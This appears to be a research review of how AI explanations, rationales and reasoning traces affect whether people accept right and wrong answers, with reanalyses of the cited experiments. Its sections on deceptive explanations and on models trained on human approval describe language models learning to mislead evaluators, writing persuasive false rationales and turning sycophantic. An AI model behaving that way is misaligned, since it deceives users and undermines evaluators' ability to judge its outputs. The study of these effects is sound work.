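*Processing fluency* is the ease with which someone takes in information, and psychologists have known for decades that people use it to judge truth. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the same statement true when its colour made it easy to read.

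Language models are well placed to benefit from this effect. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI, and found the human text more readable only about 30% of the time. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people gave fluent false text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that was not significant. They missed the errors, but the comparison cannot show that smooth wording was the reason. To test this, researchers would need to show people a clumsier version of the same false text.

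*Lost Before Translation* (2026) comes closer because it compares an original text with a rewritten one. Participants read about artificial sweeteners, either in the original wording or after a chain of about a hundred AI rewrites. They rated the rewritten text 0.5 to 1 point more credible on a seven-point scale, although their intended behavior changed much less. The rewriting had also made cautious statements more assertive, so readers may have responded to the stronger claims as well as to the polish.

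Other experiments varied the text's style without targeting its readability. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student had passed a course or someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Some also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The three kinds were similar in word count and reading level.

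People did not follow the model more as the text became more persuasive, contrary to what the researchers had expected in advance. Only the neutral explanations significantly raised reliance compared with the prediction alone. The somewhat persuasive ones came close to doing so, but reliance fell back with the extremely persuasive ones, which often contained exaggerated language that may have put people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. Since reading level hardly varied, the experiment provides little evidence about fluency itself.

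*The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested friendliness by comparing a warm chatbot with a neutral one and giving participants fact-checking tools. When the chatbots were wrong, people agreed more with the warm one. Together, these results suggest that style can affect acceptance, but they don't isolate ease of reading. The claim that easy-to-read prose makes language model errors more believable still rests mostly on older experiments with short statements.

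Easy text may also give readers a false sense that they have understood. Psychologists use the term *illusion of explanatory depth* for a related error, in which people think they know how something like a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations, but were poor at predicting what it would do next. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) suggests that a chat interface may strengthen this illusion, because explanations seemed more plausible when a language model delivered them. This is an inference from people's ratings and behaviour.

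When an explanation makes people feel they understand a model better, they sometimes do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted how a model would answer altered versions of a question, and the model's explanations made them both more confident and more accurate. However, being able to predict a model's answer is different from knowing whether the answer is right.

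### Reasons without content

In an experiment from the 1970s, Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she wanted to copy five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when she said it was "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why she needed to go first.

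Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw "placebic" ones, which were meant to contain no information. One placebic explanation was that the app needed users' details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

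Any explanation seems to persuade people, even a placebic one. On most questions about trust, the median answer was 3 out of 5 without explanations and 4 with placebic ones, and real explanations scored about the same as placebic ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four out of ten in each of the other groups.

But the placebic explanations did have some content. The one for the meals was that users would get the best result if they chose the recommended dish, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the claim about the best result is relevant to someone trying to help their mother lose weight. The four people who chose the salad said they had wanted the best possible result for her, so that claim may have persuaded them, and they may have ignored the reason. With ten people in a group, the difference between four and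 none could also be chance.

Two other experiments suggest that a bad explanation can be less persuasive than none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an image classifier that explained its decisions. They underestimated its accuracy when the explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none.

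The people in these two experiments could compare the explanation with the image or with their own opinion of the pop song, which most people would have. The diet app's users had no way of working out which lunch was best for weight loss. None of the three experiments used explanations like those language models now write. Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment did, and a sentence or two of reasons raised confidence well above its level with the answer alone. Those reasons had content, however, so the experiment can't show that empty ones would have raised confidence as much.

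### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain, and accept it unchecked if checking isn't worth it. A simple condition captures the idea. Let $q$ be the user's estimate of the chance that this answer is right, $V$ the value of avoiding a mistake, and $c$ the cost of a check that would reliably find and correct one. Checking is worthwhile when

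$$(1-q)\,V > c.$$

The researchers tested the idea in five maze studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI predicted the true one with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the predicted exit. When the prediction was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would find the mistake.

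Explanations reduced overreliance in large mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. This fits the condition, because solving a large maze takes a lot of work and following a line through it takes much less. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too.

They then made the explanations harder to use by replacing the highlighted path with a list of directions such as "left, left, up, right". Participants overrelied on the AI more with the list than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation. This counts against the rival accounts. If length or the mere presence of an explanation persuaded people, they should have trusted the AI more with the long list than with the answer alone. If ease of reading persuaded them, the highlighted path should have led to more overreliance than the list, but it led to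 less.

Overreliance also fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from one cent to fifty. If the AI is wrong one time in five, catching every error adds an average of 0.2 cents per maze at the lower bonus and 10 cents at the higher. In an exploratory study with 15 participants, the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong exit.

The mazes show what happens when an explanation exposes every mistake, but Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that most explanations don't do this. They say an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can check the answer at a glance. But if it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects,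 the reader may miss the last line, where the reviewer calls the film terrible.

Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier studies, comparing a person and an AI working together with either working alone. The team did better than either alone in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let the person verify the answer. It did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three a recommendation with a confidence score had worked without any explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and a less sympathetic reader might have classified some of them differently.

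Their argument also shows why ordinary chatbot explanations are hard to check. Suppose someone wants to know which of a maze's three exits is nearest. A path to one exit isn't enough, because they need to compare the shortest paths to all three. A language model's explanation is usually like that single path, since it gives reasons for the chosen answer and little information about the others. The explanation about Reno has the same weakness. Its sentences are all true, so checking them one by one would reveal no mistake, whereas comparing the two longitudes would have settled the question in seconds.

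### When surface cues win

The condition for checking also explains when length, polish and the presence of reasons should matter most. All three can raise $q$, the reader's estimate that the answer is right, whereas an explanation that is easy to verify lowers $c$. Suppose avoiding a mistake is worth ten minutes of a reader's time and a check takes one minute. The reader should check if $q$ is below 90%. A polished explanation that raises $q$ from 85% to 95% would stop them checking. If it also cut the check to twenty seconds, checking would be worthwhile again, because a 5% chance of saving ten minutes is worth thirty seconds.

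When readers have no practical way to check an answer, they can rely only on $q$, which they have to estimate from the text. Steyvers and colleagues' participants lacked the knowledge to check the model's reasons. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Longer explanations made them more confident. Marusich and colleagues' participants couldn't tell from a table whether a student had passed, and neutral reasons made them follow the model more.

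By contrast, the radiologists who could compare GPT-4's reasons with a scan were no more likely to follow its wrong diagnoses when the explanation was longer. This contrast fits the theory, but the experiments differ in much besides the effort of checking. Researchers varied that effort directly only in the mazes, where a simulated AI produced the explanations. For language model text, the nearest equivalent is Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which source links gave people somewhere to check and reduced their agreement with wrong answers.

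People who can check an answer don't always do so. In *The Decision to Verify*, some participants never used the fact-checking tools, while others used them for every answer because they assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. The effort of checking and the stakes were presumably similar for both groups, so the difference probably came from how reliable they thought the chatbot was.

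Accepting a wrong answer can be a reasonable decision. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts an AI answer that turns out to be wrong, the usual definition counts this as overreliance. Fok and Weld would instead judge the person's strategy by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person. Many experiments make half of the AI's answers wrong, often without telling participants. People who have learned from everyday use that chatbots are usually right will accept too many of those answers, even if the same habit serves them well outside the experiment.

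## How persuasive are rationales that argue for a false answer?

Rationales for false answers persuade people, but there is no good evidence that they persuade people more than rationales for true answers do. Some researchers report that they are more persuasive, but this result depends on how persuasion is measured.

A model can give a convincing rationale for a wrong answer for three reasons. It may be mistaken and argue for its answer as it would for a correct one. Someone may have instructed it to argue for an answer they know is false. Or it may have learned, from training on human approval, to write what people find convincing, whether or not it is true.

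Rationales for false answers look similar to readers, but how likely they are to expose the error depends on how they were produced. A mistaken model may contradict itself or cite something irrelevant. Someone who wants to mislead can discard those attempts and keep the most convincing one. Training a model on human approval has a similar effect, because rationales that people see through get low scores.

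### Mistaken models

The fact-checking experiments showed that people accept ordinary mistakes when ChatGPT explains them. To test the effect of the rationale alone, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had people answer a question, read a model's rationale without its answer, and answer again. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two smaller models, T5-3B and T5-Large. One question was whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The correct answer is no, but the rationale was that Atkins had recorded with 50 Cent and was known as "a good friend".

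Five people judged each question, and the researchers sorted the rationales by the majority's answers:

| Majority's answers | StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | OBQA (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after ("useful") | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Right both times ("unsure") | 47.2% | 29.9% |
| Wrong after ("not useful") | 35.0% | 54.9% |

Joshi and colleagues describe the last group as misleading, but it also includes rationales for questions that people had already got wrong. On StrategyQA, anywhere from 0 to 35% of the rationales could have turned a right answer into a wrong one. The rationales helped overall only if they misled people on fewer than 17.8% of the questions, so the figures don't show whether they helped.

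A more accurate model can write less helpful rationales. T5-Large answered 67% of the StrategyQA questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 60%, but people were wrong after reading 44% of T5-Large's rationales and 26% of GPT-3's. False rationales can also lead to right answers. For example, one question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. A rationale in the "useful" group dated the start of the movement to the late 1600s, some 200 years too early, but that date still pointed to the right answer.

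### Models told to argue for a wrong answer

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how much more persuasive a false label is when it comes with a false explanation. They had 589 US citizens rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the participants also saw an explanation for each label. Half of the labels were wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

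Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 write the explanations by completing "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", so they had one right and one wrong explanation for every headline. One true headline was that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. According to the wrong explanation, he had only visited troops in Germany. The researchers call the wrong explanations deceptive, although GPT-3 was only completing a sentence whose verdict they had chosen. Kim and colleagues produced their wrong explanations in much the same way, but Danry and colleagues also generated five explanations for each verdict, ranked them and checked the best, as someone running a disinformation campaign might.

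Adding up the coefficients in the paper's regression gives the average final ratings:

| | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, labelled false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, labelled true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, labelled true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, labelled false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The wrong label caused most of the change in belief. Compared with a correct label, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding a wrong explanation moved each rating by a further 0.25 points. The paper's text gives these further effects as 0.32 and 0.72, but those numbers are interaction terms, which measure how much one effect differs from another.

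A quarter of a point was still enough to change which headlines people rated higher. They rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones when they saw only wrong labels, but rated false headlines higher when they also saw wrong explanations. Even with the explanations, the average rating for false headlines stayed below the midpoint of 3, so people leaned towards disbelieving them.

Correct explanations widened the gap between true and false headlines by 0.22 points, and incorrect ones narrowed it by 0.50. By this measure, explanations would help people tell true headlines from false ones only if the AI were right more than about 69% of the time.

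*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also describes an experiment with trivia, such as whether Australia is wider than the moon. Wrong labels swayed its 610 participants more than they had swayed people reading headlines, but wrong explanations had no significant additional effect. The later paper includes these results in its tables but doesn't discuss them. The researchers suggest that people accept trivia without reasons because little depends on it. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines, so they may have had less reason to doubt the labels.

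### Did logic or knowledge protect people?

Danry and colleagues also judged whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be right if the explanation were true. One invalid explanation described an honour for research on HIV to support the headline that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Wrong explanations raised belief in false headlines by about 0.23 points less when they were invalid. Validity made almost no difference for true headlines. The researchers conclude that teaching people logic could make them harder to mislead.

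The evidence for this is weak. Each false headline had only one wrong explanation, so the comparison is between four headlines with valid explanations and seven different headlines with invalid ones. The seven included the claim that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which people may have doubted whatever the explanation. Valid explanations could also be very simple. For the headline that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it, the explanation was little more than a statement that he had offered to buy Facebook. Teaching people logic wouldn't help them reject that explanation, but having them look up the claim would.

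The participants also took a short test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. People with high scores were not significantly better at resisting wrong labels or explanations.

According to the paper, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline may be more susceptible to wrong explanations. This claim also rests on an interaction term. When a false headline was labelled true without an explanation, people one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge believed it 0.16 points less. With an explanation, they believed it 0.05 points less. Self-rated knowledge therefore gave slight protection against a label alone and almost none against an explanation, but it did not make people more gullible than others. People rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation may also have made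 them feel better informed.

People and models arguing for a wrong answer often make false statements, so checking facts may be a better defence than checking logic. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models and humans tried to persuade others of right or wrong answers. Of the language models' conversations, 51% contained false statements and 37% contained statements that were true but misleading. Human persuaders were more likely than the models to make false statements. Raters agreed least about which statements were misleading, so these may be harder to screen out.

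### False reasons for a reasonable answer

A rationale can also be false about why the model gave its answer, even if the answer is fine. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from AI assistants. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested headlines and explained them in various ways. In some cases, the researchers had told the model to give a false explanation.

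When people rated each response separately, the kind of explanation did not significantly affect how sensible or useful they found the response, or how much they trusted the assistant. Most agreed at least somewhat that they trusted it. When people ranked the responses side by side, they placed the false explanations below the ordinary ones but above a response that gave no reasons and only claimed careful thought. Some participants said this claim had put them off.

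Sharma and colleagues conclude that people are poor at catching deception when they see one response at a time. People normally use chatbots this way, so the ratings of single responses are probably the better guide to everyday trust. But most ratings were high, which left little room for differences, and a non-significant result from 99 people doesn't show that they trusted every explanation equally.

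It is also unclear what people noticed when they compared responses. The researchers assumed the ordinary explanations were faithful, but models often leave out what led to an answer. Some of the deliberately false explanations referred to random examples, so people may have ranked them lower because they were irrelevant. Since a headline has no single correct answer, the experiment can't show whether false explanations cause overreliance.

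### Models trained on approval

A model can learn to give misleading rationales without being asked to, if training rewards them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If people overlook certain errors, the second model will learn not to penalise them. The first model can then score as well with a convincing mistake as with a correct answer.

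Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained the first model in two ways, using a reward based either on judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, which stood in for human approval.

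New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
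| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training, but evaluators accepted many more of the wrong ones. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the rise. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read. In one case, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, although it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%.

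When the researchers rewarded the models for correct outputs instead, acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests the flawed rewards were responsible.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and especially easy for the models to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

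The question-answering experiment may have a weakness. In describing its training data, the original paper lists the question, options, answer and argument as inputs to the specific reward model, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the reward model couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, whereas a human with the passage could. The evaluators' judgements still show that people accept wrong answers more often when the arguments are consistent and seem well supported, but they are not good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments.

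Other evidence suggests that training on approval can make models less truthful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a model that received the top rating for more than 80% of its responses after RLHF, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, it used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this episode to illustrate the risks of such training. Neither case shows how often people accept wrong answers as a result.

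### More persuasive than the truth, or equally so?

The titles of Danry and colleagues' papers disagree about this. In a smaller experiment with 128 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest AI Systems*, measured accuracy with a score that took account of how sure people were:

| | Before explanation | After right explanation | After wrong explanation |
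|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

Averaged over true and false headlines, correct explanations raised accuracy by 23.7 points and incorrect ones lowered it by 24.2. No group saw the verdicts without explanations, so the verdicts themselves may have caused some of this effect.

The 2025 paper bases its claim that wrong explanations are more persuasive on how far people changed their ratings. For false headlines, the average change was 0.68 points after a wrong explanation and 0.39 after a right one. For true headlines, the changes were 0.94 and 0.54 points. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it is biased towards wrong explanations. People tend to lean towards the truth before they get any feedback, so a wrong explanation can move them further than a right one.

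It is fairer to measure how much the explanation changed the rating beyond the label's effect, as a share of how far the rating could still move in that direction. For example, a correct label alone lowered the average rating for false headlines to 1.68, so a correct explanation could lower it by at most 0.68, to the scale's minimum of 1.

| | Added by explanation | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
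| Right explanation, false headline | −0.07 | 10% |
| Right explanation, true headline | +0.15 | 11% |
| Wrong explanation, false headline | +0.25 | 10% |
| Wrong explanation, true headline | −0.25 | 16% |

On this measure, wrong explanations were about as persuasive as right ones, with a possible advantage when they argued against true headlines.

In earlier experiments, the same calculation gives higher figures for right explanations than for wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment, right explanations moved readers 34% of the remaining distance to full agreement and wrong ones 21%, though the underlying difference was not significant. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the figures were 67% and 29%, including the effect of the verdict. ChatGPT's wrong explanations in that experiment were unplanned mistakes, whereas Danry and colleagues selected theirs for quality.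 That may be why readers resisted ChatGPT's more, but the experiments also used different claims, models and measures.

Researchers could test this directly by choosing claims that people rate near the midpoint beforehand, half of them true and half false. Right and wrong explanations would then have equal room to shift people's ratings. Researchers could also compare a model's unselected mistakes with the most convincing of several attempts to see how much of the persuasion comes from selection.

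## Does showing the reasoning trace raise acceptance?

People who see text from a model's reasoning are somewhat more likely to accept its answer. It is less clear whether they also accept more wrong answers, because few experiments have shown people a real trace and counted right and wrong answers separately. In one that did, the trace raised acceptance of right answers and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, although the paper's abstract gives a different impression.

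A trace might well affect readers differently from the explanations in earlier experiments, because it can include failed attempts and expressions of doubt. Those passages could warn readers that the answer is unreliable, or reassure them that the reasoning was careful.

### Hiring with a score the AI never saw

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave personality the most weight determined the correct decision, and participants had to work out the pattern from ten past cases. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same ten cases but never saw a personality score.

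Participants judged 20 candidates without the personality scores and then 20 more with them. Before the second round, the researchers told participants that the AI did not have the scores. For each candidate, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and got no feedback during the task.

One group saw only the recommendation, after a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". The other groups also saw brief or extensive reasoning, which appeared at 20 words per second.

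| | Recommendation only | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without personality scores | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with personality scores | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from having the scores | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

With the personality scores, every group became more accurate and agreed with the AI less often. Agreement fell by 11.5 points among people who saw only the recommendation, but by only about 9 points among those who saw reasoning, who also gained less accuracy. These differences are statistically significant. In the first round, the rise in agreement was significant with extensive reasoning and just short of significance with brief reasoning (p = 0.053).

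The effects are small for any one person, since a rise of 4.4 points over 20 candidates is slightly less than one extra agreement. But the reasoning raised agreement even though participants had already made their own decisions and knew what the AI was missing. The extensive version had no more effect than the brief one, which adds to the mixed evidence on whether longer reasoning is more persuasive.

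### Why the same shift helps and then hurts

When a person and an AI disagree about a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, so siding with the AI improves accuracy if the AI is right in most of those disagreements. Chen and colleagues chose the formula's weights so that this would change between rounds. The AI was more accurate than people when they didn't have the personality scores and less accurate when they did.

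Suppose reasoning persuades someone to side with the AI on four more candidates in every hundred. If the AI is right about three of the four, the person gets three more decisions right and one more wrong, a net gain of two. If it is right about only one, the result is a net loss of two. This is the earlier formula $d(2p - 1)$ with $r$ in place of $p$, where $d$ is the extra share of cases in which people side with the AI and $r$ is the share of those extra cases in which the AI is right. An AI can be right about most candidates and still have an $r$ below one half, because people who have the personality scores overrule it mainly when the scores suggest a different answer, and in those cases it is often wrong.

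The gain from the personality scores is second-round accuracy minus first-round accuracy. Chen and colleagues say the reasoning modestly helped people in the first round, so worse decisions in the second round explain only part of why the gain was smaller.

The agreement figures give a rough idea of how much each round contributed. With extensive reasoning, the gain was 3.2 points smaller than with the recommendation alone, but first-round agreement was only 2.0 points higher. If the reasoning only ever moved people toward agreeing with the AI, it can't have raised first-round accuracy by more than 2.0 points. At least 1.2 of the 3.2 points must then come from lower second-round accuracy, which is about one extra mistake for every four people. The same calculation gives at least 0.7 points for brief reasoning.

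So the reasoning probably caused some overreliance. Chen and colleagues don't report agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate for each.

### What the hiring managers read

Gemini's full reasoning was too long to read for each of 40 candidates, so Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite it for both versions. For the extensive version, they asked for three alternative reasons that supported the final decision, told in the first person "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". The extensive version was therefore a post-hoc explanation written in the style of a reasoning trace.

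For the brief version, the model was instructed to cut the original down to its first sufficient line of reasoning. The prompt required a clear decision at the end and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide", so the resulting summary leaves out the trace's doubts.

In one example, the candidate scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The brief text, about 60 words long, recommended rejection because the company had turned down someone with the same experience and an education score of 4. It didn't mention that the past cases were contradictory. The company had hired someone else with an education score of 4 and even less experience, and it had hired only one of two candidates with identical scores. The AI couldn't explain these cases because it didn't know the personality scores. A reader who noticed the contradictions would have had good reason to rely on personality instead.

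Removing expressions of doubt probably makes a rationale more persuasive. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied the last sentence of the rationale in a fact-checking experiment with 68 people. People accepted 96% of answers when the model added that it was certain of its reasoning, 91% when it added nothing and 84% when it expressed doubt.

That 12-point range is larger than the 8-point effect of making the reasoning wrong. Participants accepted 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% with a flawed one. An answer could still be right when its rationale was flawed, so the 86% doesn't measure overreliance. In one example, the model correctly answered that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed rationale began by placing Miami in California. Rejecting the answer because of that error would have been a mistake.

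Sun and colleagues also varied how people saw the rationale. Acceptance was 89% when the rationale appeared with the answer, 95% when it appeared after a delay and 88% when people had to press a button to reveal it. These differences were not significant, with only 22 or 23 people in each group. Every group had access to a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether having one raised acceptance.

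Other studies of visible reasoning have not measured acceptance. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed no thinking, emotionally supportive thinking or thinking that stressed expertise. The display changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but the conversations had no right or wrong answers for them to accept.

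### Raw traces on exam problems

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues did use raw traces. They assigned 25 people to each of five displays. Each person judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random.

One group saw only the answer, and another also saw R1's full trace. A third saw a summary of the trace, for which the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to use fewer than 250 words. A fourth saw a post-hoc explanation that argued for the answer. (The fifth display gave arguments for and against it.)

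The full trace and its summary can read very differently. On one integral problem, R1 recalled a rule that simplified the calculation, then wrote "But wait: Is that property always valid?" and derived the rule again. The summary only stated the rule and applied it.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
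| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative" and conclude that both raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures for the one-sided explanation partly support this, since acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers. Their figures for the full trace do not, because it raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points compared with the answer alone and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 0.2.

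False trust was highest when people saw only the answer, yet Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it compared with no explanation. They acknowledge the answer-only result in a footnote, and suggest that people with limited knowledge can't tell right answers from wrong ones without more information. If so, the other displays helped them.

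They also conclude that only the two-sided display improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but its discrimination was 20.8 points, nearly the same as the full trace's 21.0.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Palod and colleagues stress that people shown the trace accepted 54% of wrong answers. That high rate is a good reason not to rely on traces as a safeguard, but people who weren't shown the trace accepted just as many, so the trace can't have caused it.

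### How certain these differences are

The experiment is too small to settle the matter. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points. A difference has to reach about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. (The answer-only percentages fit 96 judgements of wrong answers, which suggests that this group had 24 people with usable data.)

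Showing the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points, or about 2.2 standard errors. The one-sided explanation raised it by 13.6 points, or about 2.0 standard errors. None of the displays had an effect on acceptance of wrong answers that was close to significant. For the trace, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 14, so the data are compatible with traces either causing or preventing a good deal of overreliance.

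The 14.8-point improvement in discrimination with the trace is also uncertain. It is only about 1.5 standard errors, because the errors in both acceptance rates combine. The fall in false trust is less than one standard error. These figures treat each judgement as independent, but one person's eight judgements probably resemble each other, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

The significance tests in the paper's appendix all compare a display with the two-sided explanation. None compares the trace with the answer alone, so none tests the claim about traces. On wrong answers, the only significant result is that people accepted more with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one.

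Combining two of the published regression results gives an estimate of the missing comparison, between the trace and the answer alone. The regression adjusts for differences between people and between problems. Relative to the two-sided display, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.40 times as high with the trace and 1.39 times as high with the answer alone, which is almost no difference. For right answers, the ratios were 1.57 and 0.70, so the odds of acceptance were about 2.2 times as high with the trace as with the answer alone. These estimates agree with the raw percentages, but they have no significance test.

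### Problems that people knew how to solve

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. Those who claimed to know the answer had to give it first. Each cell of the table gives user accuracy, followed by false trust.

| Display | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
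| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Full trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Trace summary | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| One-sided post-hoc explanation | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |

Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces or their summaries seem most helpful on familiar problems, and that the two-sided display works best when people are not confident of solving the problem. On familiar problems, people shown the summary did have the lowest false trust, but people shown the full trace were much less accurate than people shown only the answer, which doesn't fit the first claim. On problems people could not solve, those shown the trace had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust across all five displays.

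The first column is based on very few judgements. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but we can work them out because the counts in each row must add up to the totals for that display. People claimed to know the answer in 35 cases when shown only the answer, 24 with the summary, 13 with the one-sided explanation and 11 with the full trace. The trace's 63.6% is 7 out of 11, and one more correct judgement would have made it 73%.

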